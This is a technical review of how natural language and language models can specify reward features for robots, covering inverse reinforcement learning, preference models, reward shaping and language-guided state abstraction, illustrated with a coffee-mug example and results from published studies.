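# Using natural language and language models to specify reward features

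## Reward features and what words can say about them

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning and robotics, a system infers what a person wants from evidence the person provides, instead of being given an objective that an engineer wrote in advance. The evidence may be a demonstration, a choice between two options or a sentence. From it, the system learns a reward function, which scores how good a state or a course of behaviour is for the person. A reward function can depend only on its reward features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop.

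Engineers long picked reward features by hand or used neural networks to learn them from large amounts of data. More recently, researchers have begun using ordinary language to specify them. If someone asks a robot for coffee and adds "not over my laptop", they have named something that matters, and a language model can turn the remark into a quantity the robot can compute. How well this works depends a good deal on what features do inside a reward function.

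### States, trajectories and the linear reward

A state describes the world at one moment. For a robot arm at a table, it might list the positions of the joints and nearby objects. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one piece of behaviour. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated an arm carrying a coffee cup, with 97 numbers in each state and 21 states in each trajectory, so a single motion contained about two thousand numbers. The person at the table cares about only a few things that one could calculate from those numbers.

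Features do that calculation. Write φ(τ) for the list of feature values of a trajectory. Much of the work on reward learning then assumes that the score is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = w·φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + wₙφₙ(τ)

Each feature weight wᵢ is a number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, its feature changes the reward. A feature can be any function of the states, so the formula is less restrictive than it looks. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) used a laptop feature that is zero while the cup is outside a fixed radius, rises as the cup comes closer, and is summed over the motion. The threshold and the shape of the penalty are both defined in φ, so w only sets the trade-offs between features.

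So whoever specifies a linear reward has two jobs: to choose the features φ, and to choose the weights w.

### The coffee mug

A robot carries an open mug of coffee to its owner across a desk with a laptop on it. Suppose three features matter: path length in metres, seconds spent over the laptop, and the mug's maximum tilt in tens of degrees. Their true weights are −1, −3 and −0.5, so one second over the laptop is as bad as three extra metres of travel, and ten degrees of tilt is as bad as half a metre. The robot can make three motions. A goes round the laptop but tips the mug by forty degrees, B takes a longer way round with the mug level, and C passes straight over the laptop.

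| Motion | Length (m) | Over laptop (s) | Tilt (10°) | True score | Score without tilt | Score without tilt or laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 4 | −3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | −6.8 | −6.8 | −0.8 |

Motion B is best. If the list of features omits tilt, A ranks first, even though it spills coffee on the desk. If the list also omits the laptop, C ranks first, although it is the worst of the three motions by the owner's standard.

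Changing the other weights cannot make up for leaving out the tilt feature. With only three motions, setting the weight on length to +1 does put B back on top, but it also rewards the robot for taking detours that serve no purpose. Now add a fourth motion, D, which follows B's route with the mug tipped as in A. Its true score is −3.4, two points worse than B's. Without the tilt feature, B and D have identical feature values, so they get the same score under every possible w.

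Bobu and colleagues show how a missing feature affects a robot that learns during a task. Their robot arm had a feature for the mug's distance from the table but none for keeping the mug upright. When a person pushed on the arm to straighten the mug, the standard learning rule changed the weight on table distance, the only weight it had, and the arm's path began to oscillate. Their method estimates how well any setting of the weights can explain the push, and shrinks the update when none explains it well. This prevents the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the mug still tips because the robot still lacks a feature for keeping it upright.

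### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Suppose now that the features are in place. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, that is, trajectories that a person provides to show the wanted behaviour. The version that most of the work on language builds on comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When the outcome of each action is certain, it gives every trajectory a probability that grows exponentially with its score:

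P(τ | w) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′

Motions with equal scores are equally likely, and people sometimes choose a lower-scoring motion but rarely one that scores much lower. With the true weights and only A, B and C to choose from, the formula predicts that the owner will demonstrate B about 83% of the time, A about 17% and C less than 1%. The model is called maximum entropy because many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average feature values as the demonstrations, and the formula gives the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference between paths beyond what is needed to match those averages.

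To learn, the algorithm adjusts w until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment is

∇L(w) = (average φ in the demonstrations) − Σ P(τ | w) φ(τ)

Each update subtracts the average feature values that the current weights predict from the average values in the person's demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain less tilt than predicted, the weight on tilt falls. The updates stop when the two averages agree.

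*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why matching the demonstrator's average feature values is enough. Expected reward is linear in those averages, so behaviour that matches them earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in the listed features. It doesn't help an owner who cares about tilt if the robot has matched only length and laptop time.

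In the original application, Ziebart and colleagues chose the reward features by hand. They modelled 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of driving, and described each route by 22 counts covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. For trips kept out of training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest roads. The features were useful, but none of them described potholes, so the model could not represent a driver who avoids a street because of them.

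### Learning the weights from choices

Demonstrating is hard work, and many systems instead show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. A preference model predicts the answer. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula again, with two trajectories to choose from instead of all possible ones. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in score. By the owner's true scores, B is 1.6 above A, so the owner picks B over A with probability 0.83. B is 5.4 above C, so the owner is nearly certain to pick B over C. The algorithm fits the weights by finding the w that maximizes the product of the probabilities of all the recorded choices.

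With a linear reward, the difference in score between A and B is w·(φ(B) − φ(A)), so a choice between them gives information only about the weights of features on which they differ. Neither A nor B passes over the laptop, so the owner could choose between them any number of times without revealing anything about the weight of the laptop feature.

### Why this evidence leaves the reward open

Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a person's exact weights an ill-posed problem, and point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. In the mug example, suppose we fix the weight on length at −1 and learn that the owner ranks B first. Any laptop weight below −0.3, combined with any tilt weight below −0.1, fits that fact equally well.

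The problem is worse when features vary together. Suppose the maximum-entropy algorithm starts with all weights at zero and receives one demonstration, B. It initially predicts an average length of 1.07 metres, but B is 1.4 metres long, so the first step raises the weight on length. Neither A nor C is longer than B, so every later step raises it again. The owner took the longer route to keep the coffee level and off the laptop, but the fitted reward puts a positive weight on length, as if the owner liked long routes.

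More data fixes this only if it includes motions in which the features do not vary together. Suppose the owner always sits directly behind the laptop, so that every recorded motion spends as many seconds near the owner as over the laptop. Weights of −3 and 0 on the two features, 0 and −3, or −1.5 each then give the same probability to every demonstration and every choice, and a million more such motions would not show which weights are right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats the general case formally and shows that both demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories can fit several reward functions even with infinite data.

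*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a system that only needs the best behaviour can use any reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. All three pairs of weights therefore work equally well while the owner stays behind the laptop, but not once the owner moves the chair.

It can also start as soon as a robot optimises what it has learned. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward functions on some 52,000 comparisons in each of three simulated tasks. The learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of fresh comparisons correctly. Robots trained to maximise them then did the following:

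| Task | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training motions approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward tracked the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Human inconsistency can't explain this error, because a known reward function generated the preference labels. The state contained everything needed to learn the correct reward, but it also contained irrelevant features. When Tien and colleagues removed such features from the reaching task, performance improved drastically, and the more of them they left in, the worse the robot did.

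### State abstraction

That result is a reason to hide irrelevant features from the learner. A state abstraction is a simplified description of a state that keeps the task-relevant features and hides the rest. The simplest kind is a relevance mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which parts of the state matter for an instruction. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot that hands over a coffee mug. The state is 19 numbers, which give positions and rotations for the gripper, the table, the laptop and a person. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask keeps the positions of the gripper and laptop and hides everything else. The learner then has far fewer chances to pick up a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that does not reflect what the person cares about.

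In the mug example, a mask that hides the gripper's rotation makes tilt impossible to compute, so motion A wins again. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper from MIT and New York University that introduces a system called FLEX, distinguishes three ways for a set of features to be wrong. It can lack a relevant feature, include irrelevant ones, or describe the right thing at the wrong level, such as tracking the laptop when the owner worries about electronics in general. Including too many features is easier to correct than leaving one out, because sufficiently varied data can drive the weight of an irrelevant feature to zero, while a missing feature has no weight to adjust.

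### What words supply and what they convey badly

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues that language is the right evidence for deciding which features to keep, because a demonstrated motion is compatible with many sets of features, while a remark about a laptop names a feature directly. On this view, language should be used to choose the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

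Experiments in which one person teaches another give this some support. In *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues paired 416 participants as teacher and learner in a game of collecting coloured shapes, some adding a point and some subtracting one. Between rounds, the teacher either typed a message or played the level while the learner watched. Learners who read messages learned more accurately which shapes were good, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complicated. Those who only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. A second experiment, with 568 participants, hid shape, colour and fill from some of the teachers, who could still see which objects were worth collecting. This made messages much less effective but barely affected demonstrations. An earlier study, *Show or Tell?* (2020), had also found that teaching with words was more precise but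 less robust than teaching by showing.

Language worked well here because the teacher and learner shared names for the relevant features. Human learners already know what a hollow pink triangle looks like. To have the same advantage, a robot first needs grounding, which connects words to the objects, actions or measurements they refer to.

Given that connection, a sentence can convey several things that motions convey poorly. It can name a feature, such as the laptop or spilling. It can fix the sign of a weight. For example, "Don't take longer than you must" rules out the preference for long routes that the single demonstration of B suggested. It can also state an exception, such as "unless the lid is closed", which would take many demonstrations with open and closed lids to convey. Such an exception usually leaves the weight alone and changes the feature, in this case from seconds over the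 laptop to seconds over an open laptop.

Words are less good at conveying quantities. "Keep it level" doesn't specify the angle at which coffee spills from the mug, and "go slowly" doesn't specify a speed. Hardly anyone could report that avoiding a second over the laptop is worth three metres of walking, though the owner's choices between motions may well reveal this trade-off. Sumers and colleagues note that teachers of music, dance, sport and medical procedures still demonstrate despite having large specialised vocabularies. People also don't keep to the proposed division of labour when they talk. "Stay even further away from the laptop" concerns both the feature and its weight, but FLEX discards the information about the weight because its model of language assumes that a correction depends only on features.

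Sentences are also short, and people leave things out because they take them for granted, forget them or do not care about them. Suppose the owner says only "bring my coffee, and not over the laptop", which does not mention tilt. A language model asked to list the relevant features may add tilt anyway, since most people dislike spilt coffee, or it may list only length and laptop time, in which case motion A would win. Do the features that a model proposes repeat the gaps in the instruction?

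Such features may also be unreliable. When Peng and colleagues asked a language model for features without showing it any demonstrations, it tended to produce many irrelevant ones. The FLEX paper acknowledges that a model's common sense works for widely held preferences but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. Even a well-chosen feature needs code that measures what its name describes. A function called "tilt" that actually measures the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis can rank motion A first just as surely as having no tilt function.

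## The view that the meaning of instructions must be learned from task data

Before large language models, a robot told "not over my laptop" could get the meaning of "laptop" only from what its builders had programmed or from examples. Much of the research of that period favoured examples. On this view, an agent should learn what words refer to in its own world from sentences that someone has paired with behaviour there. The work described here runs from 1996 to about 2021. Its results are now of historical interest, but several of its ideas are still in use.

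### Advice in code and in English

Early systems asked people for advice in a form that needed no interpretation. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), an observer watched a reinforcement learning agent, which tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The observer could type suggestions at any time in a simple programming language whose terms were already defined. The system inserted these suggestions into the neural network that estimated the value of each action, and further experience refined them. Good advice raised the agent's reward at whatever stage of training it arrived.

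Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted a learner to accept advice in ordinary English, but they wrote the advice for their test as rules in CLANG, a formal language for coaching simulated football teams. In the test, three simulated players kept the ball from two opponents. One rule was that the player with the ball should hold it if no opponent was within eight metres. Whenever a rule's condition held, the system added 2.0 to the estimated value of a recommended action or subtracted 2.0 from that of a discouraged one. The learner could still adjust its own estimates to outweigh bad advice.

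The rule about holding the ball helped, as did one about passing to a teammate in an undefended quadrant of the field. A rule about open passing lanes helped less, and a rule against passing along the edges gave no consistent benefit. The quadrant rule is especially relevant to reward features because it supplied a feature the learner lacked. The learner represented the field by 13 distances and angles that stay the same when the whole scene rotates, so it could not tell from them which quadrant a player was in.

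Kuhlmann and colleagues translated 500 CLANG rules into English and trained a parser on the pairs. The parser translated about a third of new English sentences into CLANG completely correctly. They tested the parser separately from the advised football players, so they did not measure how advice originally written in English affects play.

### From commands to reward functions

Advice about actions is limited because the right action changes with the situation. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues therefore used demonstrations in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015) to connect each command to a reward function, and let the robot plan its own actions. The learned model worked in new environments and on a robot whose available actions differed from those in training.

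A related paper explains the machinery in detail. MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, took their model of tasks and language from earlier work with demonstrations, but had a trainer reward or punish the agent as it acted. Take the command "take the yellow chair to the red room". A designer has supplied task templates, one of which pays 1 when some object is in some room and 0 otherwise. The designer has also supplied tests for properties such as being yellow or being red. The system turns each combination of template and properties into a string of tokens, and then treats English as a translation of that string, using a statistical method built for translating between human languages. The probability of a specific task t, given an English command e and a starting state s, is

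Pr(t | e, s) ∝ Σₗ Pr(l | s) Pr(t | s, l) Σ_c Pr(c | s, l, t) Pr(e | l, c)

Here l is a template and c is a set of properties that identifies the right objects. The first three probabilities are spread evenly over the options the scene allows. Only the last one, which links words to templates and properties, has to be learned. The agent plans for the most probable task and switches if the trainer's reactions make another task more probable.

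The evidence in this paper is thin. One of the authors trained the agent on seven commands, and it interpreted four of them correctly without feedback. The authors attributed one of the four to luck, and in the other three there was only one object to move.

The words here select from a list of candidate features. If the designer has written a test for being over the laptop, the agent can learn which phrases refer to it. But the agent can't learn what "keep it level" means from any number of training commands if nobody has written a function for tilt.

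### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) argued that predefined lists of objects and properties are hard to extend to complex environments. They instead learned the connection between words and actions directly from data and used it for reward shaping, giving an agent extra rewards along the way to help it learn faster.

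Shaping can go badly wrong. If the coffee robot earns a bonus for every step towards its owner and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect bonuses forever by stepping back and forth. Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021), in *ELLA*, recall a real case in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles around its goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives

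F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and nearly everything cancels:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever a trajectory ends, the bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every trajectory from that starting state. Every total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, stays the best. For the coffee robot, a step back now loses about as much reward as the step forward gained. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added bonus may change which policy is best.

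### Learning to recognise an instruction in Montezuma's Revenge

Goyal and colleagues tested their method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which players cross rooms with ladders, ropes and skulls and earn no reward until they complete a long series of correct moves. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard algorithm still scored zero in the game after more than 200 million frames.

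Goyal and colleagues cut 20 recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips. They paid online workers to write the instructions they would give a friend to play that way. After filtering, they had 6,870 descriptions, some misspelt or nearly empty.

They summarised behaviour as an action-frequency vector, the share of time steps on which the player used each of the game's 18 actions. Each correct training pair matched a description with a vector from the recording it described. For incorrect pairs, they substituted another description or a randomly generated vector. They trained a neural network called LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network) on these pairs to output a probability p_R that the description and actions are related and a probability p_U that they are not.

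While a new agent plays, the system computes the vector fₜ from all the agent's actions so far and sets the potential to Φ(fₜ) = p_R − p_U. The bonus is γΦ(fₜ) − Φ(fₜ₋₁). Suppose the instruction is "climb down the ladder", and pressing the down button raises p_R from 0.6 to 0.7. The potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the agent receives a bonus of just under 0.2.

The test used 15 tasks, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a set position and 0 otherwise. Online workers wrote three descriptions of each task, and the team trained ten agents per description for 500,000 steps. Agents with the language bonus completed 1,529 episodes on average, 69% more than the 903 completed by agents without it, although the paper's summary gives 60%. With the bonus, agents learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly slower on one.

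This bonus does not meet the potential-based condition on the game's own states. An agent can reach the same spot in the same room by different combinations of actions, so one game state can have several potentials. In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues add a count of each action to the state, which makes the potential a function of the enlarged state, and they prove that a policy that is best in the original game remains best with the bonus. The cancellation above also works for the enlarged state, but it needs the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, which the appendix does not address. If the potential is not zero, the agent keeps a leftover reward of γᵀΦ(f_T) for finishing with a mix of actions that fits the sentence, and this could change which of two nearly equal policies earns more reward.

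If the condition holds, the instruction cannot change which behaviour is best. Goyal and colleagues wanted this, because reaching the set position already defined each task and they used the words only to speed up learning. But it would not help the coffee owner if the robot's reward function lacks tilt and so gives the highest rank to the motion that tips the mug. A potential-based bonus for "keep it level" might make the robot try level motions earlier, but the tipping motion would still rank highest. To add a missing reward feature, an instruction has to change the reward function itself.

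### What the network learned, and what it made of silence

LEARN never received the names of the actions, only numbers from 0 to 17. To see what it had picked up, Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly its output rose or fell with the use of each action. One task required the agent to go left, pass under some skulls and climb down a ladder. The workers' three descriptions gave these correlations:

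| Description | Left | Down | Significantly faster learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "go to the left and go under skulls and then down the ladder" | 0.33 | 0.16 | Yes |
| "go to the left and then go down the ladder" | 0.28 | 0.36 | Yes |
| "move to the left and go under the skulls" | 0.27 | −0.63 | No |

The network had connected "left" and "down" to the correct numbers. But the third worker's instruction did not mention going down, and the network gave lower scores to agents that went down, although the task required it. Goyal and colleagues had trained the network to tell matching actions from non-matching ones, so an action the instruction does not mention counts as evidence of a mismatch.

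The network also learned "jump" poorly. Players usually jump while moving left or right, and people use similar words for all three actions. In the one task where the bonus slowed learning, two of the three descriptions included an instruction to jump.

The action-frequency vector has other limits. It discards order, so "left, then down" and "down, then left" look the same. It also contains nothing about the screen, so the network can't ground "skull" or "ladder" in an object. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the method works anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. That isn't true for the coffee robot, since the same arm movements can pass over a laptop or over bare desk. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) later extended LEARN, and the extended version completed 15 tasks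 in the same game more often on average than the original did.

### A reward function that takes a sentence as input

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, gave words a larger role by training a single reward function that takes a command and the agent's current view and returns a score. Their argument for learning rewards instead of actions is close to that of MacGlashan and colleagues. For "go to the fruit bowl", the reward function only has to detect a fruit bowl, whereas the right sequence of turns differs from house to house.

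The method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a natural-language command as an added input, and it learns from ten demonstrations of each training task. All the tasks share one neural network, which relies on the command to distinguish them. One part of the network turns the command into a list of 32 numbers, another turns the view into a second list of the same length, and the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A small number in the command's list suppresses the matching visual feature, so the list acts like a graded relevance mask, learned entirely from demonstrations.

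The experiments used simulated houses, with 1,413 tasks, 14 objects and 76 layouts. Fu and colleagues compared their method with a network that copied the best actions directly, and with a reward function fitted to the true scores, which no real learner would have. With a planner that finds the best behaviour exactly, the success rates were:

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
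|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward fitted to true scores | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

Learning a reward function clearly transferred better than copying actions, but the learned reward still failed in nearly two thirds of the tasks in new houses. One common error was rewarding the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

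The exact planner also needs a complete model of how the house works. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary reinforcement learner, success in new houses with the learned reward fell to 8.0%. Much of this was due to poor exploration, since success was only 9.2% even with the reward fitted to true scores. Adding a potential-based bonus computed from the true solution raised success to 57.5% with the fitted reward, but only to 14.9% with the learned one. Fu and colleagues suggest that small spurious variations in the learned reward mislead an agent that has not yet found the large reward at the goal.

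The commands were also simpler than the paper's phrase "natural language" suggests. A fixed grammar generated all of them, in the forms "go to X" and "move X to Y", and the test tasks combined objects that had already appeared in training.

### Learning which steps matter

Mirchandani and colleagues studied which smaller steps are relevant to a larger instruction, a question LEARN did not address. They worked in BabyAI, a grid world with artificial instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box". Their method, ELLA, first trains a classifier to recognise when the agent has completed a low-level instruction, such as "go to the red ball". As the agent plays, a second classifier learns which of these instructions are relevant to its task.

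ELLA trains the second classifier on data from the agent's successes. Whenever the agent completes the full task, ELLA records which low-level instructions it completed on the way, and keeps only those that the successes have in common. For example, if an early success includes visits to the red ball, a green key and a grey box, and a later one includes only the red ball, ELLA drops the key and the box. No one has to specify how the high-level instruction breaks down, but ELLA does need a reliable signal of when the agent has succeeded.

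The agent earns a bonus λ for each relevant step, at most once per episode. These bonuses do not have the potential-based form, so Mirchandani and colleagues protect the best policy in another way. If the agent succeeds, the system subtracts all the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, from the final reward. If the agent fails, it keeps them, because taking them away would remove the encouragement to explore. The bonus must then be small enough that no failure can outscore a success:

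λ < γᴴ r_H / |G|

where H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, and |G| is the number of low-level instructions. In the one-room version of the ball task this gave a bonus of 0.015, too small to help much. Assuming that the best policy finishes within 40 steps allowed 0.25, which did help. Much larger bonuses drew the agent away from the task and made learning unstable.

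ELLA learned faster than LEARN and an unassisted agent in four of six environments. It made no difference in a fifth, where the low-level steps were nearly as hard as the task. The gain was marginal in the sixth, which had over 1.5 million possible instructions. The agent rarely received the same instruction twice, so ELLA had few repeated successes to compare.

### The case for learning from the agent's own world

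The best argument for this approach is that what a word means to an agent depends on what the agent can sense and do. For example, no dictionary gives the number between 0 and 17 that "down" corresponded to in LEARN. Similarly, a household might use "the good mug" to mean the chipped blue one. Training on local examples can capture that usage without assuming anything about what most people mean by "good".

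In practice, though, these systems also relied on assumptions from outside the task data. MacGlashan and colleagues used a designer's templates, and Goyal and colleagues decided in advance that action counts were enough. Two of the three ways Goyal and colleagues tried to represent sentences also used word or sentence representations trained on other text. The network learns from this outside training that "hop" is close to "jump", and from the game data which action either word refers to. This is a sensible approach, but it gives up the claim that all meaning has to come from the task.

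The amount of data required is a harder objection to answer. Goyal and colleagues needed thousands of descriptions for one game. Mirchandani and colleagues used 15,000 positive and negative examples for each low-level task, even in a grid world with artificial language. To train a coffee-making robot this way, people would need to describe many recorded arm movements, and a laundry-folding robot would need a new set of recordings and descriptions.

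New words are the other difficulty. Fu and colleagues gave each word its own input, so training on "sofa" taught the network nothing about "couch". Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, noted that existing systems struggled to generalise to new goals and environments. Zhou and Small generated additional goals during training and relabelled trajectories with them. This method beat several baselines by a large margin on a navigation dataset, but it made more use of the existing data without adding knowledge of words missing from it.

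Language models removed most of the need to learn ordinary vocabulary from scratch, but researchers still use reward functions that take an instruction as input. In Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues (2025) train one on demonstrations, using a language model to decide which parts of the state matter and Fu and colleagues' approach as a baseline. Potential-based shaping is still guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, although *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses without that guarantee. Grounding is also still necessary, because a function called "tilt" has to measure tilt.

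## The view that an instruction and a model's common sense are enough

On this view, a pretrained language model has already learned which features usually matter for a task, and a short instruction is enough for it to pick them out. For example, a robot could learn the word "laptop" from thousands of recorded arm movements and still not connect laptops with spilt coffee, because nobody demonstrates that accident to a robot and few people would think to mention it in an instruction. A large language model can learn the connection from the many people who have written about it.

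The view depends on people agreeing more about what is relevant than about trade-offs. Two coffee drinkers may disagree about how far a robot carrying their coffee should detour to avoid a laptop, but both will consider the laptop relevant and the colour of the desk irrelevant. If that is typical, text written by strangers is good evidence about which features matter, even where it is poor evidence about how to weight them. Using this evidence also requires no extra work from the user, since a pretrained model links "couch" to "sofa" and "mug" to "spill" before it has any data from the robot.

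Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) offer some support from engineering in *Eureka*. Their system writes reward functions as code. When they started it from rewards that experts had written, it improved on them in every task they tried, even when the expert's reward was poor. They suggest that the experts had picked the right variables but combined them badly, because picking variables is mostly common sense, while combining them takes experience with reinforcement learning. If this hypothesis is right, choosing features is the easier half of the job.

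### Accepting and rejecting features from a list

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this idea, called language-guided abstraction (LGA). The system first turns the scene into text, for example a list of objects with their positions in the image. A language model then uses the instruction to accept or reject each candidate feature. Finally, the system rebuilds the observation with only the accepted features and trains a policy on it.

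LGA doesn't learn a reward function. It uses behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in a set of demonstrations. But it needs the same decision about which features count, and it makes that decision with words alone. Its loss function is

L = E[ ‖π(f̂(s, ℓ)) − a‖² ]

Here s is the scene, ℓ is the instruction, a is the demonstrator's action, f̂ stands for the three steps together, and π is the policy. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. In LGA the policy receives f̂(s, ℓ) but not the instruction itself. Behaviour cloning from instructions usually uses π(s, ℓ) instead, so a single network must learn from a few demonstrations what the words mean, what is in the picture and how to move.

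Training changes the policy π but not f̂, so if the language model rejects a feature that matters, more demonstrations cannot restore it. Peng and colleagues also tried a more cautious version that gives the policy both the original image and the reduced one.

### "Something that holds water"

The experiments took place in VIMA, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm. Each of its 29 object types can come in any of 81 colours or textures, so there are 2,349 kinds of object the robot might have to pick up. Suppose the instruction is to bring something that holds water, and there is a striped bowl and a wooden letter E on the table.

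The first step describes the scene in text as a striped bowl at one position and a wooden letter E at another. In the second step, GPT-4 is given the instruction and a single candidate type or colour, and must decide whether the target object could have it. It reasons step by step, then answers yes or no. Going through both lists takes 110 questions. Peng and colleagues give the right answer as pan, bowl and container, in any colour, since colour doesn't affect whether an object can hold water. That leaves 243 of the 2,349 kinds of object. In the third step, an image editor sets the bowl's pixels to one and all others to zero, which removes the letter E. The policy only has to learn to pick up whatever remains, which should also work for a tiger-striped pan that never appeared in a demonstration.

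For the closest command in the experiments, "something I can drink water out of", GPT-4 accepted the bowl and the container but not the pan. The answer key included pans, though leaving them out is defensible because few people drink from them. Under GPT-4's list, a pan on the table appears as blank space. The training scenes also came from that list, so the policy would not have seen a pan during training either.

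The model judges each candidate in a separate query, so nothing keeps its answers consistent. When asked for a consonant with a warm colour on it, GPT-4 accepted dark red and green stripes but rejected red and green stripes. When asked for a vowel with multiple colours, it accepted plain yellow. The answer key also wrongly omits the letter T from the consonants, although GPT-4 included it.

### What the experiments found

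Peng and colleagues used 13 tasks: nine in which the arm moved an object to a goal, two in which it rotated an object, and two in which it swept a block while avoiding an obstacle. They trained policies on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested each policy on 20 scenes. LGA succeeded more often than ordinary instruction-following imitation at every number of demonstrations. One comparison method also received the simulator's outlines of all the objects, so LGA's advantage didn't come only from knowing where things were.

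In the user study, 18 people from around MIT specified the relevant features both by typing them into a file and by correcting a file that GPT-4 had already filled in. Half started with each method. Correcting took significantly less time on every task, and the resulting policies did about as well as those from the lists people typed themselves.

Part of that saving probably came from the form people had to fill in. "Bring me the heart" is easy to understand, but to specify it by hand a participant had to copy the names of all 81 colours into the file. A button marked "any colour" would have saved much of that time without a language model. People may also have saved time by approving a completed list without reading it. The study measured how long they took, which doesn't show how carefully they checked.

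Two further tests changed conditions after training. In one, the policy was trained on objects in some colours, such as red and blue, and then tested with pink ones or an extra distracting object. In the other, it was trained on scenes containing either a tomato or an apple, then tested on scenes with both and a new command, "Bring me a fruit". LGA beat the comparison method in both tests. A variant that gave the policy only the names of the relevant features, which don't show where anything is, without the reduced image, did worse than the full method.

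The fruit command is broad but complete, although Peng and colleagues describe it as ambiguous. The word "fruit" contains all the information the model needs to accept both objects. "Bring my coffee" is harder because the laptop and the tilt of the mug matter, and neither is in the instruction.

The last trial used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, which had to bring a fruit to a person and throw away a drink. It learned each task from one demonstration and handled changes such as a water bottle in place of a soda can. Without a simulator to supply the objects, the system used a segmentation model to outline them and a captioning model to name them. Most of the failures came from the captions, because an object without a usable caption never becomes a candidate and the language model cannot accept it.

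### What the design took for granted

In the VIMA experiments, the simulator supplied perfect outlines and correct names for all the objects, which removed the kind of error seen with Spot. Three of the researchers also wrote the "true" feature sets from which they drew the test scenes. This is reasonable for hearts and letters, where anyone could check the answer. The results are less informative about households, where the true set depends on who is giving the instruction, because matching the researchers' list shows only that a model shares their common sense.

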